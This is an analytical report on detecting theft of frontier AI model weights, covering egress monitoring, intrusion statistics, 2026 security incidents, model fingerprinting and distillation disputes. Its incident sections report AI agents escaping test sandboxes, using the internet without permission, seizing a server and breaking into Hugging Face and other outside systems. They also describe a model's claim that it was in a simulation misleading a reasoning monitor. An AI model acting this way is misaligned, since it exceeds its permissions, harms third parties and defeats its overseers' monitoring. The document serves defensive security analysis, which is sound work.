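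Even the leaks that the test missed were slow, at most about 0.03 bits per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, a thief who controlled every server of a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day could leak just under 1 GB a day, assuming about four bytes per token. Stealing 2 TB of weights would take almost six years, or seven months if the thief compressed them tenfold. A real service also produces far more than 250 answers, so the test might catch some of these leaks later. But a low leak rate doesn't protect small secrets such as passwords, which fit into very few answers.

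The experiment also compared the test with the rule from Rinberg and colleagues, set to raise an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. The rule raised an alarm on at least 98% of the honest streams and on none of the streams from the attacker without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't recommended using it this way, and their limit on leakage doesn't depend on doing so. But the comparison does show that a good way of scoring single tokens doesn't necessarily make a usable alarm.

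Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers, so at least one frontier developer has taken an interest in the method. The main tests in both papers used open-weight models much smaller than the models a misuse argument would cover. To cite the method as evidence, a developer would have to report the leak rates it can detect on its own models and servers.

### What network monitoring can't see

All these methods monitor data that leaves over a network the developer monitors, so they would miss someone who carries the weights out of a building on a drive. A 2 TB drive fits in a pocket. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who steal servers or storage devices. Guards, locked cages and encrypted drives can make such a theft harder, but evidence about them has to come from inspecting the buildings.

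Copies of the weights on other companies' computers are another gap in monitoring. A cap on Anthropic's own network doesn't limit what leaves the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offer its models, and Anthropic may depend on these partners for the records. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the company has promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and argues that this includes teams at these three partners. A large cloud company is unlikely to risk its business by stealing a customer's model, but an employee or intruder there might steal it, and the developer's own traffic records wouldn't show the theft.

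Insiders with approved access are hard to detect because their work can look like theft. Developers have to copy weights to new data centres, partners and backups, so an egress limit needs exceptions for them. An employee who sends an approved copy to the right place and later takes another copy from there may never trigger an alarm. Two-person approval helps if the second person understands the request and isn't involved in the theft. Rinberg and colleagues list developers' machines and backup systems among the routes out that checking a model's answers doesn't cover.

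Monitoring also cannot detect thefts that ended before it began. Anthropic announced its egress limits on the day it released Claude Opus 4, after it had trained and tested the model. To judge whether the limits support the no-theft premise for Opus 4, a reader would need to know when they first covered every copy of its weights. Monitoring can end early too, because Anthropic said it might turn off the ASL-3 measures for a model that turned out not to need them.

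The sequential test can also miss an intruder who is already present when monitoring begins. If a server is leaking data during calibration, the resulting mismatches become part of the test's baseline, and the same leak can continue afterwards without raising the score.

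## How long theft and intrusion have gone unnoticed

If a monitoring system has never raised an alarm, either there was nothing to find or the system missed something. Records of how long intruders have stayed hidden from organisations that were looking for them can help judge which is more likely. Such records exist for ordinary companies, for victims of state espionage and, since 2026, for two frontier developers. None of these cases is a known theft of a frontier model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence about whether such a theft has happened.

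### Mandiant's figures for 2025

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives statistics from investigations of targeted attacks during 2025 by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a system before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

| How the victim first learned of the attack | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
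| Its own staff or systems found evidence | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider told it | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker told it | 14% | 44% |

Someone who steals weights for private use has no reason to reveal the theft, unlike a ransomware gang, which has to contact the victim to demand payment. Excluding the cases in which the attacker told the victim, outsiders raised the alarm in about 40% of intrusions (34 ÷ 86). According to a longform.social summary of the same report, these victims learned of the intrusion after a median of 25 days, compared with nine days for victims that found it themselves.

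The overall median also combines criminals with spies, who go unnoticed for much longer. The median was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant thinks the number of these cases probably explains the rise in the overall median from 11 to 14 days. The overall median can therefore rise because the mix of attackers has changed, even if victims find each kind of attacker as quickly as before.

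Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that lets them return to a network, went unnoticed for much longer, an average of 393 days, although a few very long cases can raise an average more than a median. Mandiant warns that a company that keeps its logs for the standard 90 days can't work out how such an intruder got in. Some intruders also erase logs, and the victim may then have to assume the worst about what they took.

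Moving 2 TB of weights under a cap of 50 GB a day takes at least 40 days, and half of the spies in Mandiant's cases stayed hidden for at least three times that long. Under a cap of 5 GB a day it takes at least 400 days, which is about the average dwell time in the BRICKSTORM intrusions. The comparison is rough because an intruder spends part of the dwell time finding the weights and getting access to them.

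### The intrusions that nobody counted

An intrusion enters Mandiant's statistics only if someone discovers it and the victim then hires Mandiant. The statistics therefore omit spies who were never discovered, who matter most to the premise that the weights have not been stolen.

Suppose that spies break into 100 companies, and that the intrusions which eventually come to light have a median dwell time of 122 days. The number still hidden after 122 days depends on how many ever come to light:

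| Intrusions eventually discovered | Still hidden after 122 days |
|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 55 |
| 40 of 100 | 80 |
| 10 of 100 | 95 |

Mandiant would report the same median in all three cases. Even in the most favourable row, more than half of the intrusions are still undetected after four months, so a developer that has gone that long without an alarm can't conclude that it would probably have discovered a spy.

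Any theft of a recent AI model that has already been discovered would have a short dwell time, because the model is new. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so a theft of its weights that takes three years to discover could not have come to light by late 2026.

Some biases probably work in the other direction. Companies are more likely to hire outside investigators for serious intrusions than for ones their own staff stopped within an hour, so the sample may leave out many quick detections. Frontier developers may also have better monitoring than the average victim. But neither point is strong evidence about how long the most skilled spies go unnoticed. RAND's observation that most advanced intrusions last for years is consistent with Mandiant's 122 days, since Mandiant's espionage cases include less capable groups and exclude intruders who are still hidden.

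The figures are most useful as a minimum. They show that spies often stay inside companies for months, but not how often a developer would catch one.

### Espionage cases, from entry to discovery

In September 2019, hackers entered the network of SolarWinds, an American software company. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. From March 2020 they used SolarWinds' software to reach its customers, including several US government departments. FireEye, a security company that owned Mandiant at the time, discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own network.

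By then, the hackers had been inside SolarWinds for about 15 months. The US government eventually counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies whose networks the hackers had explored further. Many of these victims had large security teams, but most learned of the intrusion only because another victim had noticed it. If FireEye had missed it too, the operation might have gone on much longer, and statistics for 2020 would have omitted it.

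Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, had legitimate access to the company's network. According to US prosecutors, he began uploading confidential files about Google's AI chips and software to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. In December 2023 Google noticed a later upload and questioned him, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. Google then learned that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investor event in Beijing. It searched its older records and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after they began. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

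Google had kept the records that exposed Ding, but nobody recognised what they showed until the company had another reason to suspect him. He took documents, which are much smaller than weights and so easier to hide in ordinary traffic. His case still shows that an insider can go unnoticed for more than a year at a company with a great deal of security expertise.

In a third case, the victim knew of the intrusion more than a year before the public did. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, reportedly because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. The public learned of the breach from The New York Times in July 2024. An outsider who counts publicly known thefts will therefore miss some that the victim knows about,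 as well as those that nobody has discovered.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with installing it. They also allege that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' dealings with Saudi Arabia. He has not been convicted, and without an installation date, the case doesn't show how long the device went unnoticed. An OpenAI spokeswoman cited the company's recent actions as evidence that its security programme works.

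Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told The Indian Express that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Wide access makes theft both easier and harder to detect. If hundreds of employees open a file for work, a spy who opens it does nothing unusual.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) could hack. Some of the agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. The following timeline comes from a technical report OpenAI published in August.

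| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders responsible for incidents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network | Staff on call linked it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
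| 5 July | Another alert followed after the agents had overloaded a server | Staff found that the agents had taken control of the server, replaced it, and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents were active inside Hugging Face's live systems | OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
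| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and recognised that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI recognised the attack nine days after it began and about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents using the internet without permission. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them.

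OpenAI had three alerts from its monitoring tools and one sighting by its own staff, but people misjudged them or did not pass them on. In June the staff on call had an innocent explanation, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. The July outage was partly luck for the defenders, because a careful spy would have tried not to overload anything.

OpenAI's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and its staff found the credentials themselves. But the alert was about OpenAI's systems, and the company needed information from Hugging Face to connect them with the attack.

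Hugging Face stopped an intrusion sooner. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the AI agents' entry into its live systems to 11 July and the end of their access to 13 July. But the agents were conspicuous, with about 17,600 actions recorded by Hugging Face over the whole campaign. A human spy with months to work could do far less each day.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. All three alerts and the May sighting fall outside that period, so most of what the public knows about OpenAI's detection comes from OpenAI.

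OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the system had to catch. The system also relies partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, which a human thief would not produce.

### Anthropic's three incidents, then four

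OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for anything similar, and by 24 July it had found the three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest was in April. Neither Anthropic nor the company that ran the test environment had known the test machines could reach the internet. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

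In these cases, three organisations could have noticed something, but none did for up to three months. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic deserves some credit for searching voluntarily, but it did so because another company had published bad news. Without that news, the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

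Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents. Anthropic later reported a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The July search of about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the models wrote and did, had missed a set from other test runs with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR.

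Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search is much better evidence than the first, both because it was larger and because it was shown to detect such incidents when it found four that Anthropic already knew about. A developer searching its network logs for stolen weights could run a similar check by first staging a few thefts and seeing whether the search finds them.

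However, monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic ran a newer set of these monitors on the original three incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model had written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true. Anthropic reports that a separate system, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

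### An improper login and a missing log

Contractors used Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026, within days of its limited release. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). This wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company learned of the access from someone else rather than from its own monitoring.

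Unauthorised use of this kind should be easier to notice than use of stolen weights, because the contractors had to send their questions through a system that could record them and a thief with a private copy would not. Slow detection of an improper login would therefore be a bad sign for detecting use of a stolen copy. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would have noticed someone copying the weights, because different systems monitor the servers that store them.

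The longest gap in Anthropic's record was the eleven months to April 2026 in which biological classifiers did not screen some contractors' traffic, a total of 133 million exchanges according to The Next Web. It involved no intruder. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging that would have revealed the problem, so the logs would have contained no warnings, just as if the filters had been working and had found nothing.

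An alarm on the weights could also stop working without anyone noticing, and a developer can guard against this by regularly triggering the alarm on purpose. Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could check them later for misuse, but no such check is possible if the failed alarm is also the only record of what left a server.

Critics can fault OpenAI's and Anthropic's detection records partly because the companies published them. thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing failures that it did not have to disclose. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. A developer that has published nothing may have had fewer failures, but it may also have looked less carefully or kept quiet about what it found.

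### Whether the weights are better watched

A developer can object that these incidents happened in test environments and among contractors, while it guards the weights much more closely. Some evidence from Anthropic supports this. Anthropic said that the tests ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. In its August post on security, it described a company-wide effort that began in April 2026 and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and expanded the monitoring of individual machines. By Anthropic's own account, this work did not cover the test environments.

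There is also reason to expect that weight theft would be easier to detect. Strange behaviour is normal in a hacking test, which is why OpenAI's staff dismissed the June alert. A server that stores weights should have few legitimate users and tasks, so any other activity would stand out. A thief would also have to move much more data than the agents did. One private file that OpenAI's agents downloaded was 731 megabytes. A 2 TB set of weights is about 2,700 times as large, or about 270 times as large if compressed tenfold.

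But a developer can be wrong about how well it has isolated a system. Anthropic believed that its test machines had no internet access, but nobody had checked. OpenAI's test systems had no direct access, but the agents found an indirect route through a service the systems shared. A rule that blocks outgoing traffic from the systems that hold the weights is good evidence only if someone has tried to get data past it.

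The separation between test systems and a company's other systems can also fail. OpenAI's agents took control of part of its research infrastructure, and Axios reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A human intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool's alerts. OpenAI said that the agents' activity did not affect customer data, but it later moved the weights of the models involved into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations. This suggests that some weights had been less well protected until then, although they belonged to experimental models that OpenAI never meant to release.

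Better sensors around the weights would not have fixed the mistakes people made in May and June. If the same staff handle alerts from test systems and weight servers, they may bring the same habits to both. They may take an alert about weights more seriously, but a developer would have to show this with staged thefts or with records of how staff handled past alerts.

The agents were also easier to detect than a good spy would be. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide what it was doing in any of the four incidents, and the company's search relied on transcripts that recorded the models' actions in full. The nearest equivalent for a human thief, who leaves no transcript, is network and file-access logs. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected and reviewed such logs for its test environments, and complained that the company had not answered.

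The 2026 incidents are too few, and the systems and intruders too different, to give a detection rate for stolen weights. They do make it unreasonable to accept a developer's word that it would have noticed a theft, because OpenAI and Anthropic both missed serious incidents for weeks or months despite having monitoring. The argument that developers would notice because weights are better guarded is plausible for theft by a criminal gang or a careless insider, who would have to move a great deal of data past people watching for it. It is much weaker for theft by a state, because the spies behind SolarWinds stayed hidden for more than a year from organisations that also believed they were guarding their most sensitive systems.

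## Signs of a stolen model outside the company

A developer might learn of a weight theft from outsiders, just as FireEye exposed the hackers inside SolarWinds and OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to recognise what its own agents had done. A copy might turn up online, a criminal might offer one for sale, or a government might pass on a warning. A confirmed copy would be nearly conclusive evidence that the weights have left the company's control. Finding no copy is much weaker evidence that they haven't, because a careful thief may keep the copy hidden.

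### Two leaks that became public

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral sold only as a service. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model.

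Outside evidence worked well in both cases because the leakers published the files, so Meta and Mistral could compare them with the originals. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in at the developer. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders, so a traffic cap or a red-team exercise on their own networks would probably not have revealed either leak.

### Criminal markets and official warnings

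Investigators search criminal markets by joining the forums and chat groups where people sell stolen data and looking for offers that mention the developer or its models. They then ask the seller for a sample. A piece of the file is much stronger evidence than answers to a few questions, because even a few kilobytes could not realistically match the original exactly by coincidence. Many offers are likely to be fake, since a fraudster can easily pass off a free model as a famous one.

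These searches find only sellers who advertise. They could expose a widely available copy, as in Anthropic's variant 6, but probably not a private sale or a spy's copy. A developer could test its investigators by having someone else post a convincing offer of a fake copy and seeing whether they find it.

Published threat reports mostly don't cover stolen models. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers seven kinds of harm, including hacking, fraud and distillation, but not weight theft. That omission isn't evidence for or against a theft, because the report is about people who misused Claude through Anthropic's own service.

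An intelligence agency that watches another state's networks might notice a stolen model that no market search would find. In a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI urged model developers, cloud platforms and resellers of AI services to share intelligence with each other. Their concern was distillation, but the same contacts could pass on a warning about stolen weights. However, an agency may keep quiet to protect its source, so a developer that has received no warning has learned little. It would learn somewhat more if it asked directly and the agency said it had looked.

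### Matching the weights

If investigators obtain a suspicious model file that the thief hasn't changed, they can compare it directly with the original. A thief who wants to hide the file's origin might shuffle the weights, compress them or train the model further. Investigators then need a fingerprint, a property of the model that survives these changes.

A model stores its weights in tables of numbers called matrices. Every matrix has singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. Swapping the rows changes the matrix but not its singular values. A thief can reorder the rows of a model's matrices in this way, and make matching changes elsewhere so that the model still works, without changing the singular values.

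*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) builds a fingerprint from the singular values and eigenvalues, a related set of numbers, of a model's attention weights, which control how the model relates the words in a text to one another. Further training changes these values, but usually much less than they differ between unrelated models. *SELF* reports that the method still recognised models after further training, after some of the weights were deleted, and after the weights were stored less precisely. It also reports fewer false matches than earlier methods.

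A thief can also add new layers to a model or widen its existing ones, and then train it further, so that its weight matrices no longer match the original's in size. *FNF* (2026) deals with this by giving both models the same inputs and comparing which of their artificial neurons respond together. Rearranging the weights does not change these patterns.

Zhang and colleagues' method requires the suspect model's weights, and FNF requires access to the activity inside the model, so neither can work from the model's answers alone. Investigators can get this access if the thief publishes the weights or the police seize a machine that holds them, but usually not if the thief only sells access to the model over the internet.

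### Planted marks

A developer can also mark its model in advance by training it to give a particular strange answer to a secret question. A tester can then check a suspect model by asking it the question, even if the model is only available through an online service. If the answer is strange enough, an unrelated model will almost never give it by chance.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tested how well marks of this kind survive changes to the model. The marks still worked after the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, and most of the marked models kept them after further training on general instructions or medical conversations. A thief who didn't know about the mark might therefore fail to remove it. The results are weaker evidence that a mark would survive a thief who knows how the developer plants its marks and trains the model specifically to remove them.

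The developer has to plant the mark before the theft, whereas it can calculate a fingerprint from the original weights at any time. But if the developer plants a different mark in each partner's copy, it will also be able to tell which partner a leaked copy came from.

### Recognising a developer from one text

Sometimes a tester has only a piece of text that the suspect model wrote. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 developers write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then showed each text to another AI model and asked which developer's model had written it, without giving it a list of candidates or access to the web.

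Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 20% of those from the other eight developers' models. Even Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five models at naming the exact model that wrote a text, did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

The false matches are a serious problem for anyone looking for stolen weights. The three strongest models attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They made the same mistake with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu). If a tester gave Opus 5.5 equal numbers of texts from Claude and Kimi K3, nearly half of the texts it attributed to Claude would come from K3.

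Training can also change the result considerably. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, but it misattributed nearly all of K3's to Claude. If training can make another company's model write like Claude, a thief could probably train a stolen copy of Claude to write like another model. A match in writing style is therefore a reason to investigate further, and the lack of a match doesn't rule out theft.

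### Why distillation looks like theft

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, can produce a model that shares the original's style, some of its abilities and even its fingerprint without anyone copying the weights.

*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested whether a fingerprint in a model's answers to maths problems carries over to new models trained on its answers. The researchers trained each new model on 1,000 of the fingerprinted model's answers, varying the share that came from maths. They then asked each new model 100 maths questions and counted a match if at least 22 answers had the fingerprint. When none of the training answers were about maths, no test answer had it. When 50 were, 57 test answers had it, and when 800 were, 93 did. A developer that finds this fingerprint in a rival's model has good evidence that the rival used its model's answers, but the fingerprint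 doesn't show that the rival has its weights.

A fingerprint taken from the weights should distinguish a stolen model from a distilled one, because a distilled model has different weights. A developer could also use separate software to add a mark to its model's answers. A rival's model trained on those answers might pick up the mark, but stolen weights run without that software would not produce it.

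A model that gives the wrong name for itself is even weaker evidence of theft. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of OLMo-3-32B, an open model. Before any training as an assistant, the model called itself GPT in 25.6% of answers and Claude in 4.0%. After training on answers written by humans, it called itself GPT in 45.5%. The internet is full of text about well-known chatbots, so a model can pick up their names without theft or distillation. In another LessWrong post, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, the models tested gave a name other than their own in about 8% of answers to short questions overall.

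Testers can also be misled about which model they are testing. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anyone who tested "Kimi" through that service could have been testing Claude and found a perfect match.

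The developer's own records can help it tell distillation from theft. Large-scale distillation usually takes a great many requests, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of it, such as accounts that run day and night or new subscriptions that reach their limit almost at once. If a rival's model closely resembles the developer's and the records show no such campaign, theft becomes more plausible, because a thief can generate as many answers as they like from a private copy. However, the rival may have distilled the model without sending the developer any suspicious requests. Anthropic reports, for example, that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A company that has distilled a model could also have stolen its weights.

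Some researchers try to detect distillation by examining the suspect model itself. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the suspect with a related model, such as an earlier version, to see whether the suspect is more familiar with a third model's answers. Its results suggest that Alibaba's QwQ-32B may have learned from DeepSeek-R1, but the researchers call their findings about real models preliminary. They also had no suitable earlier model to compare with OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

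Distillation can remove some of the protection that a developer's misuse argument relies on, even if nobody has stolen the weights. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not transfer to a distilled model, and that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers used to train it contain little about those subjects.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July 2026. Its capabilities alarmed the American government, and Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, soon accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform to do this, and that the platform could switch between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. Moonshot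 had not responded when NDTV published its story.

CyberScoop noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some had highlighted K3's technical innovations. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May, before Fable 5 had been available for long enough to distil, but this claim is no better documented than the accusation.

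In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the agencies' accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

Anthropic published more detail, but its account differs somewhat from the government's allegation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. Its September threat report counted over 23 million more between May and July, and described how Moonshot had extracted Claude's reasoning from saved conversations. But the report said the campaigns Anthropic had found were aimed at its Opus-class models. It did not name K3, and the only attempt on Fable it described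 was by Zhipu, which gave up. The report included only some of Anthropic's cases, so it neither confirms the government's claim about Fable nor shows that the claim is wrong.

| Claim | Who made it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale | Anthropic and the US agencies | Fairly detailed, but it comes from company records that outsiders can't check |
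| K3 writes like Claude | Desai and colleagues | Strong, since other researchers can repeat the test |
| Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers | Kratsios and the US agencies | Weak: the similarity fits the claim but doesn't identify Fable as the source |

Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from the company's own work.

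These accusations are about distillation, even though Kratsios and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, both described it as stealing. They are not evidence that Moonshot has a copy of Claude's weights. Because K3's weights are public, Anthropic could investigate whether K3 was built from Claude's weights by comparing the two. A clear negative result would be good evidence that it was not, but it wouldn't show whether Moonshot or anyone else has an unreleased copy of Claude's weights.

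### "No rival has a model like ours"

In 2024 the consulting firm Gladstone AI investigated security at the leading American AI companies, in coordination with the US State Department. Edouard Harris, one of its founders, told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at one of these companies was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the company's work had appeared in China. The story is third-hand, since an insider had described the conversation to Gladstone, and Harris didn't name the company. The argument is still worth examining because it is tempting and other people may make it too.

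The argument assumes that a thief would reveal what they had stolen. A state that wants a model for hacking or weapons research would rather keep it secret, partly so that the victim doesn't improve its defences. Even a commercial rival might keep the stolen model private and use it to generate training data for its own model, which would then look like the result of ordinary distillation. A thief may also need months to find enough computing power or adapt the model, so a recent theft might have no visible effects yet.

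The absence of a similar model in public can be quite strong evidence against theft by someone who wants to publish the model, but very weak evidence against theft by a spy. As an invented example, suppose a developer starts with a 10% chance that someone has stolen its weights, and then sees no similar model in public. If the likely thieves are spies, and only 5% of them would have let such a model appear by now, the chance of theft falls to about 9.5% (0.095 ÷ 0.995). If they are people who want to publish the model, and 90% of them would have done so by now, the chance falls to about 1.1% (0.01 ÷ 0.91).

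The argument therefore provides some evidence against theft by an employee who believes that powerful models should be public, or by a company that urgently needs a better product. Moonshot, the company that released K3, is an example of the second case. NIST, the American standards agency, published tests of K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the American models that were best at hacking reached step 28.5. If Moonshot had stolen one of those models and released it under its own name, K3 should have done better. The result is not evidence either way about which models Chinese intelligence services might have.

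The argument also gets weaker as rivals catch up. NDTV reports that, according to AISI, leading Chinese open-weight models now match closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. When the gap was wide, a Chinese model that suddenly matched the best American one would have been a striking sign that something was wrong. As the gap narrows, such a model becomes more likely to appear without theft, and a developer could then no longer cite its absence as evidence that its weights have not been stolen.

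## How much confidence the evidence can give together

If a developer has had no alarm, no outside warning and no report of a copy for sale, it has some reason to think that nobody has stolen its weights. How confident it can be depends on how likely a theft was in the first place and how likely the developer was to notice one. Bayes' rule combines these two probabilities.

### What silence is worth

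If 1,000 developers each have a 20% chance that a state intelligence service steals their weights, on average 200 will lose them. If developers notice 20% of such thefts, 40 of the 200 find out and 160 don't. The other 800 also get no alarm, assuming their monitors never give false ones. So 960 developers get no alarm, and 160 of those, or about 17%, have lost their weights.

Now suppose that the attacker is a criminal gang with a 2% chance of success, and that developers notice 90% of its thefts. The gang steals from 20 of 1,000 developers, and 18 of them notice. Of the 982 developers that have noticed no theft, only two, about 0.2%, have lost their weights.

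These percentages are invented, as are the other inputs to the calculations below unless a source is named. The rule behind them is general. Let *p* be the prior probability of theft, meaning the probability before anyone considers the lack of alarms. Let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Then:

*probability of theft given silence* = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

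The top of the fraction is the chance that a theft happened and nobody noticed. The bottom is that chance plus the chance that no theft happened and no false alarm went off. The table shows the result when *f* is zero.

| Detection rate | Prior probability of 2% | Prior probability of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 17% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.25% |

Audits and red-team exercises mostly help a developer estimate *p*, because they examine how hard the weights are to steal. Staged thefts and searches of old logs and criminal markets help it estimate *d*. A developer with excellent defences and no monitoring may have a low *p*, but years without an alarm should not make it any more confident that its weights have not been stolen.

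False alarms have little direct effect on the result if they are rare. Raising *f* from zero to 10% moves the result in the state example only from 17% to 18%, and the e-process is designed to keep *f* to 1% over a monitor's whole life. If a monitor goes off as often without a theft as with one, *f* equals *d* and its silence is no evidence either way. False alarms do more damage by teaching staff to ignore alerts, which lowers *d*.

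A developer faces both gangs and states. If the two risks above are independent, the chance that at least one of these groups has the weights is 16.8%. Monitoring that catches 99% of the gang's thefts instead of 90% would reduce this to 16.7%. The improvement may be worth making for other reasons, but it hardly affects how likely the no-theft premise is to be true.

### The objection that the prior is a guess

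Nobody has measured the 20%, and a sceptic can fairly object that the formula only turns one guess into another. Public records don't help much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, which evidently leaves out leaks such as Meta's. If states had stolen five models by then, and each theft had a 20% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a one in three chance that the public knew of none (0.8^5). Red-team results also leave a wide range of possible success rates, up to 45% after five failed attempts.

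A misuse argument has to assume some probability that the weights are stolen. If a developer adds up the risks from customers, jailbreaks and stolen passwords but leaves out theft of the weights, its total is the same as if it had set that probability to zero. Zero is also a guess, and for a state attacker it is harder to defend than 5% or 20%.

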